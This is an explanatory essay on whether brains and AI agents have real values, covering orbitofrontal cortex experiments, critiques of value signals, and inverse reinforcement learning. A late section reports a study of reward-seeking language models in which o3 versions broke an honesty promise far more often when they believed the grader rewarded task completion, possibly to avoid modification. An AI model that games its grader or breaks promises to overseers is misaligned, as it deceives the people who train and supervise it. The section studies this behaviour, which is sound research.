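A 125-microamp current during the second offer also made choices noisier. Ballesta and colleagues recognised that such a strong current might have affected nerve fibres between other regions, so they used only 5 to 15 microamps for the 2022 study. They ran 49 sessions with the current during the first offer and 42 with it during the second, typically with around 400 trials each. The weak current left the relative value of the juices unchanged. It made choices noisier during the second offer but not the first. The monkeys made no more errors than usual and responded just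 as fast, which suggests that they hadn't lost interest.

A monkey has to value both offers, but it can compare them only after seeing the second. Ballesta and colleagues therefore concluded that the current disrupted the comparison and that the region takes part in it. But a current that disturbed the monkey's memory of the first offer might have had a similar effect. More importantly, noisier choices are weaker evidence for values than biased ones. Moving coins at random between Ana's envelopes would also make her shopping erratic, even though she never compares the value of two baskets. The 2020 biases are harder to explain without something that represents how good each offer is.

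### Silencing the region in rodents

If the orbitofrontal cortex is where animals compare values, then silencing it should disrupt their choices. To test this, researchers either use a virus to give neurons a light-sensitive protein or work with animals genetically engineered to produce it. They then shine light through an optical fibre to switch the region off for a few seconds at a time.

Kuwabara and colleagues used light to silence the lateral part of the region in seven mice. The relative value of sugar water rose in some sessions and fell in others, and every mouse's choices became noisier. Most of the mice also relied more on simpler patterns, such as favouring one side or repeating their last choice. The light had no noticeable effect in three mice that lacked the light-sensitive protein.

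The researchers also recorded from 717 neurons in eight mice, of which 301 responded to some aspect of the task. They tested 12 variables the neurons might encode. Four of these explained 91% of the responses that all 12 together could explain: the value of the offer on the same side of the body as the neuron, the side the mouse chose, the side the sugar water was on, and the value of the chosen option. Mouse neurons therefore track the value of whatever is on a given side, rather than the value of a particular juice as monkey neurons do.

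Researchers had found that silencing parts of the orbitofrontal cortex in rats did not affect their choices. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) taught six rats to choose between food pellets in flavours such as banana, bacon and chocolate. Symbols on two touchscreens showed the flavour and number of pellets on offer. Across 50 sessions, the average exchange rate between two flavours was 1.65 pellets to one, whether or not the researchers silenced the medial part of the region. A shift of about a tenth would have been statistically significant. The silencing itself worked, because it changed how the rats behaved in a task where they had to work increasingly hard for each reward. The group had already silenced the lateral part in rats making the same kind of choice, and had found no effect there either.

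Kuwabara and colleagues think the earlier experiment on the lateral part may not have silenced enough neurons. Viruses infect rat neurons less reliably than mouse neurons, and the earlier experiment, which used rats, relied on a less powerful silencing method. The rats also did the choice task first, so the virus had less time to spread than it did before the later task, which showed that the silencing worked. Timing is a less convincing explanation of the result for the medial part, because Gardner and colleagues began those tests seven or eight weeks after injecting the virus and saw no effect emerge over about eight more weeks.

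Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, suggest that the rats in earlier studies may have developed habits. An animal that has seen the same pairs of options many times could learn a response to each pair and no longer need to compare values. To prevent this, Gore and colleagues trained their rats with one picture at a time. Each picture stood for an amount of blackcurrant or lemon water, and the rats saw pairs of pictures only in the test sessions. The researchers then silenced several brain regions and two of the pathways from the orbitofrontal cortex.

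| What the researchers silenced | Rats | Choosing the larger reward | Preference between flavours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbitofrontal cortex | 12 | Worse | Disrupted |
| Dorsomedial striatum | 6 | Worse | Unchanged |
| Prelimbic cortex | 7 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Mediodorsal thalamus | 6 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Pathway to the dorsomedial striatum | 7 | Worse | Unchanged |
| Pathway to the mediodorsal thalamus | 6 | Unchanged | Unchanged |

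The dorsomedial striatum lies deeper in the brain and helps to produce goal-directed actions. When a rat chose the larger reward, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex predicted its choice of side an average of 24 milliseconds before activity in the striatum did. When it chose the smaller reward, activity in the striatum predicted the choice 45 milliseconds earlier than activity in the cortex. These timings and the effect of silencing the pathway from the cortex to the striatum suggest that good choices depend on a signal between the two. Rats kept their flavour preferences when the pathway was silenced, so the cortex may send information about flavour by another route.

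The habit explanation fits Gardner and colleagues' rats, which had practised the choice task for months, but it can't fully explain the findings. Kuwabara and colleagues' mice always chose between the same two liquids and had practised for at least five days, yet silencing still disrupted their choices. Gardner and colleagues prefer the explanation that several overlapping circuits can each support this kind of choice. On either explanation, an animal could sometimes choose by comparing values and sometimes by using a table, and its choices might look much the same.

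Gore and colleagues also ran a control task with one picture per trial, so the rats had no choice to make. The rats responded faster to pictures that signalled more reward, even with the orbitofrontal cortex switched off. They evidently still had information about how good each picture was, so the region seems necessary for using that information to choose, but not for storing it.

### What a value signal would have to do

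Hayden and Niv argue that neuroscientists have been too quick to treat value signals as an established fact. They accept that the brain can calculate values when it needs to, but doubt that it normally chooses this way. They define a value as a single number for how much an item is worth, on a scale that covers every kind of good, from oranges to leisure. The number belongs to the item itself, so it should stay the same whatever the alternatives are.

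Many recordings don't meet this standard. In 1999 Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz found that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019) also found that when monkeys see two options in turn, many neurons respond to the second according to how much the two differ in value. Hayden and Niv think such neurons reflect the result of a comparison, which leaves open what the brain compared.

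Defenders can answer much of this by pointing to how the cells adjust to the range of offers. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that changing the range changes the firing of offer value cells but not the monkeys' preferences, so some later stage must correct for the adjustment. The biases in the stimulation experiments also suggest such a correction. If the same extra firing moves choices further when the range is wide, the rest of the circuit gives each spike more weight. A signal can therefore change its scale and still carry a value, as long as later stages correct for the change.

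Hayden and Niv also object that other variables change along with value. A better reward attracts more attention, excites the animal more and makes it move more vigorously, and a neuron could be responding to any of these instead of to value. Even a neuron that responds only to an option's identity can look like a value cell when there are few options. Suppose a neuron responds to three options at three random rates. Two of the six possible orders rise or fall steadily with value, so a third of such neurons would seem to encode it. With six options, only two of the 720 possible orders would do so. This problem is therefore more serious for experiments with three or four rewards than for the juice tasks, which use many combinations of type and amount.

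They propose two stricter tests. In the first, if a picture signals 0.1 ml of juice, two such pictures together should produce the same response as a different picture that signals 0.2 ml. As of 2021, they knew of no experiment that had tried this with new combinations. In the second, experimenters make people choose an item more often just by drawing attention to it, which shouldn't change what it is worth. A true value signal should stay the same when the preference changes, but activity also changes in the regions associated with value.

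The second test is stricter than a realist needs. Attention training that makes someone choose a snack more often may also make her want it more, and a neural signal that records her wants should then change with her preference. Hayden and Niv recognise that nobody can check whether a neuron follows value or preference, because nobody has a measure of value apart from preference. But a realist about preferences can leave that question open and ask whether changing the signal would change many choices in the expected way. The signal doesn't have to cover every kind of good for that purpose, either.

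### Choosing without values

Hayden and Niv describe several ways to choose without calculating an overall value. Someone choosing between two flats could compare rents, take the cheaper flat if the difference is large enough, and compare locations only if it isn't. Experiments in which people uncover information piece by piece suggest that they tend to compare options one feature at a time, rather than adding up everything about one option before looking at the next.

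A swarm of honeybees chooses a home in a similarly piecemeal way. Possible sites differ in about 20 respects that matter, such as size and exposure to wind, but each scout checks only three or four and judges even those badly. Scouts that like different sites compete to recruit supporters until one site wins. An observer would find that how strongly a scout advertised a site correlated with the site's quality, even though no bee had worked out the site's overall value. Brain activity could likewise correlate with an option's value even if no part of the brain computes that value.

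Hayden and Niv favour the alternative that animals learn directly what to do. In an *actor-critic* model, the critic learns how much reward to expect in a situation, averaged over everything the animal might do there. The actor becomes more likely to repeat an action that turns out better than the critic expected, and less likely to repeat one that turns out worse. Suppose four actions earn one, two, three and three drops of juice. The actor may end up giving them weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The animal then gets as much juice as possible, but the weights don't show that two drops are better than one, or that the last two actions are equally good.

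Stefano Palminteri and colleagues found evidence in 2015 that people learn something like how good an option is relative to its alternative. Their participants learned which of two options won more often, and separately which of two others lost less often. Suppose the worse of the winning options earns 25p on average and the better of the losing options loses 25p. When participants were later offered those two together, they tended to choose the one that lost money, because it had been the better option in its original pair and the other had been the worse. They wouldn't have done this if they had learned what each option was worth.

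The result is good evidence that people often store how an option compares with its usual alternatives, but it doesn't rule out that they also store what the option is worth. The actor-critic model also contains values, because its critic estimates how good each situation is. To calculate this, the critic has to put different kinds of reward on one scale. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that such models presuppose a common scale for rewards, though not one with all the properties that economists require.

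A learner with only fixed responses should also struggle with new combinations. The actor with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0 would have no basis for choosing between its first two actions if the other two were removed. Gore and colleagues' rats had learned about the pictures one at a time, but when offered two, they took the larger reward on 82% of trials. Practice over the three test sessions could explain some of this. Still, this kind of flexibility distinguished the device with ten stored numbers from the one with a table.

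### Too many value signals

Researchers found value signals in so many parts of the brain that Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, called them an embarrassment of riches. The signals appear in the orbitofrontal cortex, in areas that control movement, and even in the visual cortex, which handles the first stages of sight.

Stott and Redish consider three explanations for why value signals appear in several brain regions. The regions might all do the same calculation, but they think this unlikely, because the signals differ in detail and some come from areas with quite different functions. Value might instead adjust other signals, for example by making a neuron in the visual cortex respond more strongly to something worth looking at. Or the brain might contain several decision-making systems that each calculate value differently and control behaviour in different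 circumstances.

They also warn that a region can be active without contributing to what the animal is doing. Neurons in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, track a rat's location even in tasks the rat can do without a hippocampus. A value signal might likewise contribute nothing to a particular task. Recording from more regions therefore makes the realist's problem harder, because it adds candidates without showing which ones affect the choice. Gore and colleagues' experiment was more informative, because silencing ruled out two of the four regions they tested, at least for that task.

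If several systems do work out values, those values may conflict. Stott and Redish wonder whether this explains some of the inconsistencies that behavioural economists have found in people's choices. Chater's explanation is instead that people have no settled values. Someone with two conflicting values could choose as inconsistently as someone with none, so only evidence from inside the brain would distinguish them.

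### One currency or several

It seems that a person must put an orange and an evening off on the same scale to choose between them, and many neuroscientists believe that the brain has such a scale, which they call a *common currency*. Brain scans offer some support. The same areas, including the orbitofrontal cortex and the striatum, become more active for larger sums of money, nicer smells, better food, more attractive faces and more beautiful scenery. When people trade money for a look at an attractive face, activity in one of these areas tracks their exchange rate between the two.

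Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that there is no such currency. They think people can compare options only with respect to a particular value that matters at the time, which they call a *covering value*. Suppose a university is choosing between two candidates for a job. One scores 62 on a standard index of publications and 4 out of 10 for teaching, and the other scores 40 and 7. The university can easily tell who is the better researcher and who is the better teacher, but Walasek and Brown deny that any further scale of "academic quality" settles whether 22 points on the index outweigh three points for teaching.

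Someone without a common scale can still choose by counting how many comparisons each option wins, but her preference between two options may then reverse when a third becomes unavailable. Walasek and Brown imagine three flats ranked on seven features. The first flat comes top on three features and the others on two each, so the first seems best. If the second flat is let to someone else, the third beats the first on four of the seven features, so she now prefers the third. People often reverse their preferences like this in experiments. Walasek and Brown think these reversals are easier to understand if people never had an overall score for each option.

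Walasek and Brown don't accept that brain scans show the brain computing utility. In simulations, a model of a chooser who decides only by the feature on which the options differ most can make nearly the same predictions as a model of one who calculates utilities. Brain activity could therefore correlate with utility even if nothing in the brain computes it. One defender of value-based models replied that this method fails for goods with no features in common, and that choices between such goods are "ubiquitous in the life of humans and other animals". Walasek and Brown think this reply supports their argument, because the defender concedes that people often face choices between things that share no obvious scale.

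The defender has the stronger argument about the simple method, which needs features it can compare. But Walasek and Brown can appeal to other methods, and people could also choose between unlike goods by considering one covering value and ignoring the rest. The single-neuron results don't settle the dispute, because two juices can easily share a covering value such as taste.

Realism about values doesn't depend on the outcome. If Walasek and Brown are right, a person may have a real state that ranks jobs by free time and another that ranks them by pay, but nothing that fixes how much pay makes up for a loss of free time. Either state could still cause many of her choices, so she would have values even without a utility function that combined them.

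### A map of the task

In the early 2010s some researchers proposed that the orbitofrontal cortex has a different role. They suggested that it represents the animal's current task as a *cognitive map* of the possible situations and how actions lead from one to another. Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, gives the example of a pedestrian on the south side of a busy street. If she crosses now, she has a 60% chance of reaching the north side and a 40% chance of ending up in hospital. If she waits, she stays where she is. The map consists of these situations and probabilities, and it would be the same for someone who did not want to reach the other side.

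Some situations on the map are hidden, meaning the animal cannot tell them apart by what it sees. Nicolas Schuck and colleagues scanned people while they judged the age of either the face or the house in overlapping pictures. The rule for which one to judge required them to remember the previous trial. Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex reflected the hidden facts they had to keep track of. Other researchers have found neurons in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex that encode something other than value, namely which rule is in force.

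Studies of brain damage also pose a problem for value theorists. Monkeys with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex learn just as well as healthy monkeys which objects bring rewards, and they remember what they learned before the damage. They have trouble only when circumstances change. If experimenters let a healthy monkey eat its favourite food until it is full, it will then choose objects that bring some other food. Monkeys with damage to the central part of the region typically keep choosing the food they are full of, and seem to be acting on the value it had before the meal.

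Padoa-Schioppa has replied that the values animals use in choosing may be unrelated to the values they use in learning. His monkeys have finished learning by the time he records from them, so he thinks evidence about learning is irrelevant. This is a reasonable answer to the finding that monkeys with brain damage learn normally. It is a weaker answer for the monkeys that are full, because they are making a choice in which a change of value ought to matter.

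The map theory also has difficulties. Mark Baxter and colleagues taught monkeys to earn one reward by picking objects from one set four times in a row, and the next by picking once from another set. Nothing on the screen showed which stage they had reached, so they had to keep track. Monkeys with extensive damage to the orbitofrontal cortex did this as well as healthy ones. Researchers have also found maps of this kind in the hippocampus and elsewhere, so mapping a task can't be the orbitofrontal cortex's special contribution.

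Barack uses the dispute to examine how theories about the brain change. Supporters of the map theory developed it by combining old puzzles about brain damage with mathematical models of learning, not by using new tools or discovering new parts. Barack thinks the main change was in what researchers thought the region computes. A researcher who thinks it multiplies the size of a reward by its probability will focus on experiments on choice and set aside those on learning, while one who thinks it identifies the current situation will do nearly the reverse. Both can cite a large body of evidence, because each treats the other's best results as less relevant.

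The two theories overlap, because supporters of the map theory accept that the map can record the value of a situation, among other things. Eric Knudsen and Joni Wallis have proposed that the region sets or updates the values of situations that other areas represent. This would explain why monkeys with damage there keep choosing a food they no longer need. It would also fit Gore and colleagues' finding that rats with the region switched off could still respond to the promise of a larger reward, but chose badly when they had to weigh one reward against another.

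## Why behaviour alone does not fix an agent's values, 2000 to 2026

AI researchers who want a machine to learn what people value usually have only a record of what people do, whereas neuroscientists can record from an animal's brain while it chooses. Since 2000, AI researchers have developed methods for inferring values from these behavioural records, but they have also proved that the records leave much about those values undetermined.

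### Working back from actions to rewards

In reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a system a *reward function*, which assigns numbers to situations or actions. To earn as much reward as possible, the system learns a *policy*, a rule for what to do in every situation. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the reverse problem of finding an agent's reward function from its optimal behaviour. They thought a solution could help machines learn skills from experts, and could show what an animal or other natural system is optimising.

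*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) explains why many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Suppose a woman at a drinks stall always picks tea over coffee. A reward function that gives both drinks the same number fits her choices, because it makes every choice equally good. Multiplying all the rewards by ten also leaves the best choice unchanged, as with utilities. She may also pick tea for its taste or because it is cheaper, and nobody can tell which until the prices change.

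Observing the agent in new situations can remove much of this ambiguity. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers tasks that add known rewards to the agent's own unknown ones. If the woman turns down £1 to switch to coffee but accepts £2, tea is worth between £1 and £2 more to her than coffee. If two reward functions lead to the same choices in every possible task of this kind, they can differ only by a constant added to every situation, which never affects a choice.

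Observers rarely have such complete data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, found that several common kinds of data fit more than one reward function equally well, however much data there is. This ambiguity is often harmless. As *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, acting optimally for the agent requires only a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one, just as a waiter can bring the woman tea without knowing how much she prefers it.

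All of this assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Real people make mistakes, so Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a model in which better options are only more likely. If tea is worth t and coffee c, then

P(tea) = e^(βt) / (e^(βt) + e^(βc))

where β measures consistency, like η in the formula for the mice's choices. If the woman picks tea 88% of the time, β(t − c) must be about 2. Tea is better by 2 if β is 1, and by 1 if β is 2. But if β is −1, which describes someone who tends to pick the worse option, tea is worse by 2. Her choices fix only the product, so the observer has to assume that β is positive.

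### One choice, three agents

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without any such assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy and must infer which planner and reward function produced it.

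The woman who picks tea could be any of these agents:

| Agent | Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser who likes tea | Picks the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Minimiser who likes coffee | Picks the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Fixed rule with no values | Picks tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

The maximiser, the minimiser and the agent that follows a fixed rule all make the same choice, but a waiter who wanted to satisfy their preferences would bring tea to the maximiser and coffee to the minimiser. The rule-following agent has no preferences to satisfy.

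Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. Their one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the rewards and always returns the observed policy. The woman's choice is therefore compatible with any reward function.

Suppose the woman likes tea, likes coffee or is indifferent, and a planner assigns tea or coffee to each case. There are eight possible planners, which makes 24 pairs of a planner and a reward function. Seeing her pick tea rules out 12 pairs, but it leaves four planners for each taste. An observer who began by treating all the pairs as equally likely would still consider the three tastes equally likely.

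Watching her for longer would not help, because the observer in the theorem already knows what she would do in every situation. Not knowing her values can also harm her. If each drink is worth between −1 and 1 to her, a waiter who brings the wrong one could leave her worse off by up to 2. Tossing a coin reduces the largest expected loss to 1, and no strategy can guarantee less. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result that any policy for helping the agent risks at least half the worst possible loss.

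### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. This measure doesn't favour sensible explanations over ones that seem far-fetched, like the minimiser, which a scientist would normally reject for something simpler.

A planner and a reward function can together reproduce all of a person's choices, and be about as simple as any pair that does, without showing anything about what she cares about. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces her choices is a billion bits long. Any pair that fits her choices also reproduces them, so it can't be much shorter than that. A planner that ignores the rewards and just makes her choices needs only a few more instructions than the shortest program, so a pair that uses it can be about as simple as any that fits. The same is true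 of a planner that picks the highest reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else. It is also true of a planner that picks the lowest reward, paired with a reward of −1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else.

Even a sensible pair of planner and reward function has an alternative of almost the same length that produces the same behaviour from opposite rewards. The alternative reverses the sign of every reward and adds an instruction for the planner to reverse it back.

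Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible pair is probably longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify which of the person's actions are mistakes and how large they are. For example, it would have to specify how much of a student's bid for a bottle of wine came from thinking about her social security number. People disagree about these judgments, and sometimes change their minds about whether a choice was rational.

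A good objection to the conjecture is that if the person's brain really does weigh up options, the shortest program for her choices may do so too, and the empty pairs would then contain her values under a misleading description. But that would not deal with the mirror images. Occam's razor can count against those, though how much depends on the programming language used to measure an explanation's length. In a standard formal version, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so if the two reversals took ten bits, the mirror image would be 1,024 times less likely than the sensible pair. But in a language with a built-in command for picking the lowest number and none for picking the highest, the sensible pair could be the longer one.

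### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed counting something as an agent's goal only if it is much simpler than the behaviour it explains. A reward for doing whatever the agent does is as complicated as the behaviour itself, so it doesn't count. Winning at chess does count, because the rules are short and playing well is hard. On Kosoy's measure, a policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if, for some goal and some set of expectations about the world, every policy that does as well is at least g more complex than the goal and expectations combined. One version includes computing time and memory in the complexity, because a very short program could play perfect chess if it had time to search every possible game.

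This removes the empty explanations. It also excludes minimisers, because it considers only goals that the policy achieves. The woman at the stall scores about zero, since "pick tea" is no more complex than "tea is good". But a complex policy might score well on several different goals. Kosoy conjectured that for sufficiently intelligent agents, any such goals would call for nearly the same actions, but later came to think the conjecture's formal statement was false.

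Armstrong and Mindermann think an observer needs *normative assumptions* to infer an agent's values from its behaviour. These are assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People evidently share some of them, because they often agree about one another's mistakes. David Lewis's principle of charity is the normative assumption that the person being interpreted has basic values like ours.

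Such assumptions can be quite detailed. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) inferred preferences while allowing for particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future. Suppose a man buys a doughnut whenever he passes the bakery, but often takes a longer way home to avoid it. If he simply makes random errors, then either the doughnuts or the detours are a long series of mistakes. If he gives too much weight to immediate pleasure, both make sense, and he would probably prefer to eat fewer doughnuts.

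Researchers still rely on assumptions like these. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a system that infers an agent's desires, beliefs and goal from its path by assuming that the agent takes close to the shortest route. The paper acknowledges that strongly irrational movement would break the link between intention and behaviour. Such assumptions are less safe for language models than for animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that we can guess most of an animal's motives, such as feeding and fleeing, and so infer its beliefs from what it does, but that we are often unsure of both the motives and the beliefs of a language model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) considers the usual assumptions of inverse reinforcement learning unlikely to hold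 for such systems.

An interpretationist might accept all this and add that if several interpretations predict equally well, no further fact makes one of them right. That is reasonable if we only want predictions, but *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes predicting people from working out their preferences in order to satisfy them. The maximiser and the minimiser make the same choice, so the interpretationist's view does not help the waiter satisfy their preferences.

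### Looking inside the agent

Armstrong and Mindermann also give an example in which the agent's workings settle the question. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house of kings and tens. Only one of the 990 hands Bob could hold would beat hers, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls, matching his bet so that they compare cards.

Alice calls in a poker hand against Bob. She may want his money and be relying on the cards, which make her almost certain to win. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and be relying on his confidence, which suggests that he will. These two possible reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

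Suppose Alice is a program. In one version, one line of code estimates her chance of winning from the cards, and the next calls if that chance is above a half. In the other version, the first line estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour, and the next calls if it is below a half. Anyone who can read the code can tell which Alice is trying to win the money.

This works only if the parts of the program mean what their names suggest. A variable named "chance of winning" might hold something else, and neurons don't have names. Researchers who look inside a brain or a language model therefore use probes and interventions to establish what each internal state represents.

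### Formal tests of whether a system has goals

Before asking which goal a system has, one can ask how far it makes sense to describe it as having any, a distinction that *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) draws. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They compare two descriptions of a system. A *device* follows a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an *agent* acts to achieve a goal, with some errors. If the two descriptions start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

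P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

A falling stone counts as a device because a goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain the curve of its path. A thermostat is a borderline case because its rule and its goal are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is easier to describe as wanting to win than by listing its many internal numbers.

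Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four balloons. As an agent, the triangle could have any of four goals, one for each balloon. As a device, it responded only to its last move and to what was in front of it, which still allowed about 280 trillion different rules. Their results imply these odds:

| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
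|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The inefficient route was stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one because that balloon was hard to reach, and a simple rule would be unlikely to get there.

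The odds depend heavily on which explanations the observer considers. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. An observer who assumed that goals never change would favour the device by about a trillion to one, whereas one who allowed for changes would favour the agent by hundreds of trillions to one. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective. They also chose the four possible goals by hand. Including a goal that rewards every action equally would have made any behaviour optimal. Since their agents err at random, the method could misjudge a mediocre chess player who is plainly trying to win but keeps making the same kinds of mistake.

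In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that the method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly is perfectly suited to stopping the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

The main example is a mouse on ice with a square on either side of it. The mouse moves the way it intends 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it heads left, its chance is 30%. Left would become the better choice if the cheese were usually on the left, or if the ice were so slippery that the mouse usually went the wrong way. If the mouse learns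 of either change and starts heading left, it is adapting to the effects of its actions.

The same approach can separate what the mouse values for its own sake from what it values as a means. Suppose an experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it valued its position only as a way to get cheese. In general, an agent counts as valuing something for its own sake if it still adapts to changes in how that thing comes about when the thing no longer affects anything else. The agent must also stop adapting when its decision no longer has any effects.

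These criteria have some odd consequences. An existing thermostat isn't an agent, because it would keep switching on a heater that someone had converted to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues treat the process that trains a reinforcement learning system as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, which can no longer change. The values attributed to an agent also depend on what the experimenter measures. If she left the cheese out of her model, she would conclude that the mouse valued its position for its own sake.

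This test can rule out some explanations of why the woman picks tea, but not all of them. Suppose she uses a vending machine and someone swaps the buttons, with a clear notice. If she presses the other button, she wasn't following a rule to press a particular one. But the minimiser who likes coffee would also switch, and so would a look-up table with an entry for each arrangement of the buttons. Kenton and colleagues exclude the minimiser by assuming that agents maximise what they value. Their test still improves on watching alone, because it shows which changes in the world a system responds to.

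### Changing beliefs to tell values apart

The same approach works with beliefs, since someone who acts to bring about an outcome should act differently if she comes to believe that a different action will achieve it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* to separate two explanations of how language models behave. Developers train the models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated *grader* scores their answers. A model might learn to do what its developers intend, or it might learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards (*reward-seeking*). Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

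Telling a model in conversation that the grader wants something different is an unreliable test, because the model may notice it is being tested. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers instead changed the model's beliefs by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. The documents described what the grader and others preferred but not how AI systems behaved, so the model couldn't simply copy behaviour from them.

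Changing beliefs about the grader alone had not worked in preliminary experiments. A model that learned that the grader liked a certain style of code might infer that users liked it too, and adopt it for their sake. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader wanted a feature, f, and that users or OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is then

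rate of f when the grader wants f − rate of f when the grader wants the opposite

A positive score means the model sides with the grader, a negative score means it sides with the other party, and a model that follows a fixed rule scores zero.

To check the method, the researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, to please the grader, a second to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please.

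They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run without safety training. In one test, a model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
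|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 programming tests, the models' tendency to side with the grader rose on average during training, while their behaviour in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

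Davidson's interpreter had to work out beliefs and desires together, but here the experimenters set the model's beliefs and observed how it behaved. The result is good evidence that the later version's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. But the documents may have had other effects. Both sets made the earlier version break fewer promises than it had before reading any, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty. Comparing the two copies removes such an effect only if it is equally strong in both.

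The experiment also can't show why a model sides with the grader. The model might want approval for its own sake or as a way to avoid modification. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking and limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested.

### Describing values and specifying them

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another alignment researcher, distinguishes two purposes for talking about an agent's values in *Descriptive vs. specifiable values* (2022). A *descriptive* account summarises what the agent does or how it works as an attempt to push the world in certain directions. This may be all we need to help the agent, because we can push in the same directions. An account of *specifiable* values would also explain what caused the agent to have those values instead of others and when it would keep them. It would show how to get a particular result by changing the values or the process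 that produced the agent.

The clearest example is a machine that predicts the outcomes of its actions and scores them with a stored utility function. An engineer can redirect it by rewriting the function, as with the device that stores ten numbers. Benson-Tilsen doubts that people contain a component like this, since many built-in mechanisms influence their behaviour without being what they call their values. Even the machine is less simple than it looks, because its utility function has to refer to some understanding of the world, and gaining that understanding might change what the machine values.

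A descriptive account can be accurate but of little help to someone who wants to change an agent. "It sides with the grader" describes the later version of o3 well on the tests that Højmark and colleagues ran. A developer might try to correct this by penalising the model whenever it broke a promise. But the researchers warn that this could merely teach a reward-seeking model that the grader disapproves of broken promises in that setting, and leave it seeking the grader's approval as much as before.

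## Values as objects in an agent's model of itself or its world, 2024

People have to work out what they themselves value, just as outside observers do. A woman may say she thought she wanted a promotion, but got it and found that it didn't matter to her. She talks as if she had held a false belief about her own values and has corrected it. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that such beliefs are about something fictional, as beliefs about Harry Potter are, but can still be right or wrong.

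### How people could learn their own values

It is hard to see what could count as evidence about one's values, because facts about how the world is don't seem to imply anything about how it should be. Philosophers call this the *is-ought gap*. Wentworth and Lorell had proposed in an earlier post that the evidence is reward, meaning the brain's own signals, such as enjoyment and disgust. In their model, the brain repeats what was rewarding, but it also keeps an estimate of what it values and revises that estimate after a reward, as it would any other belief.

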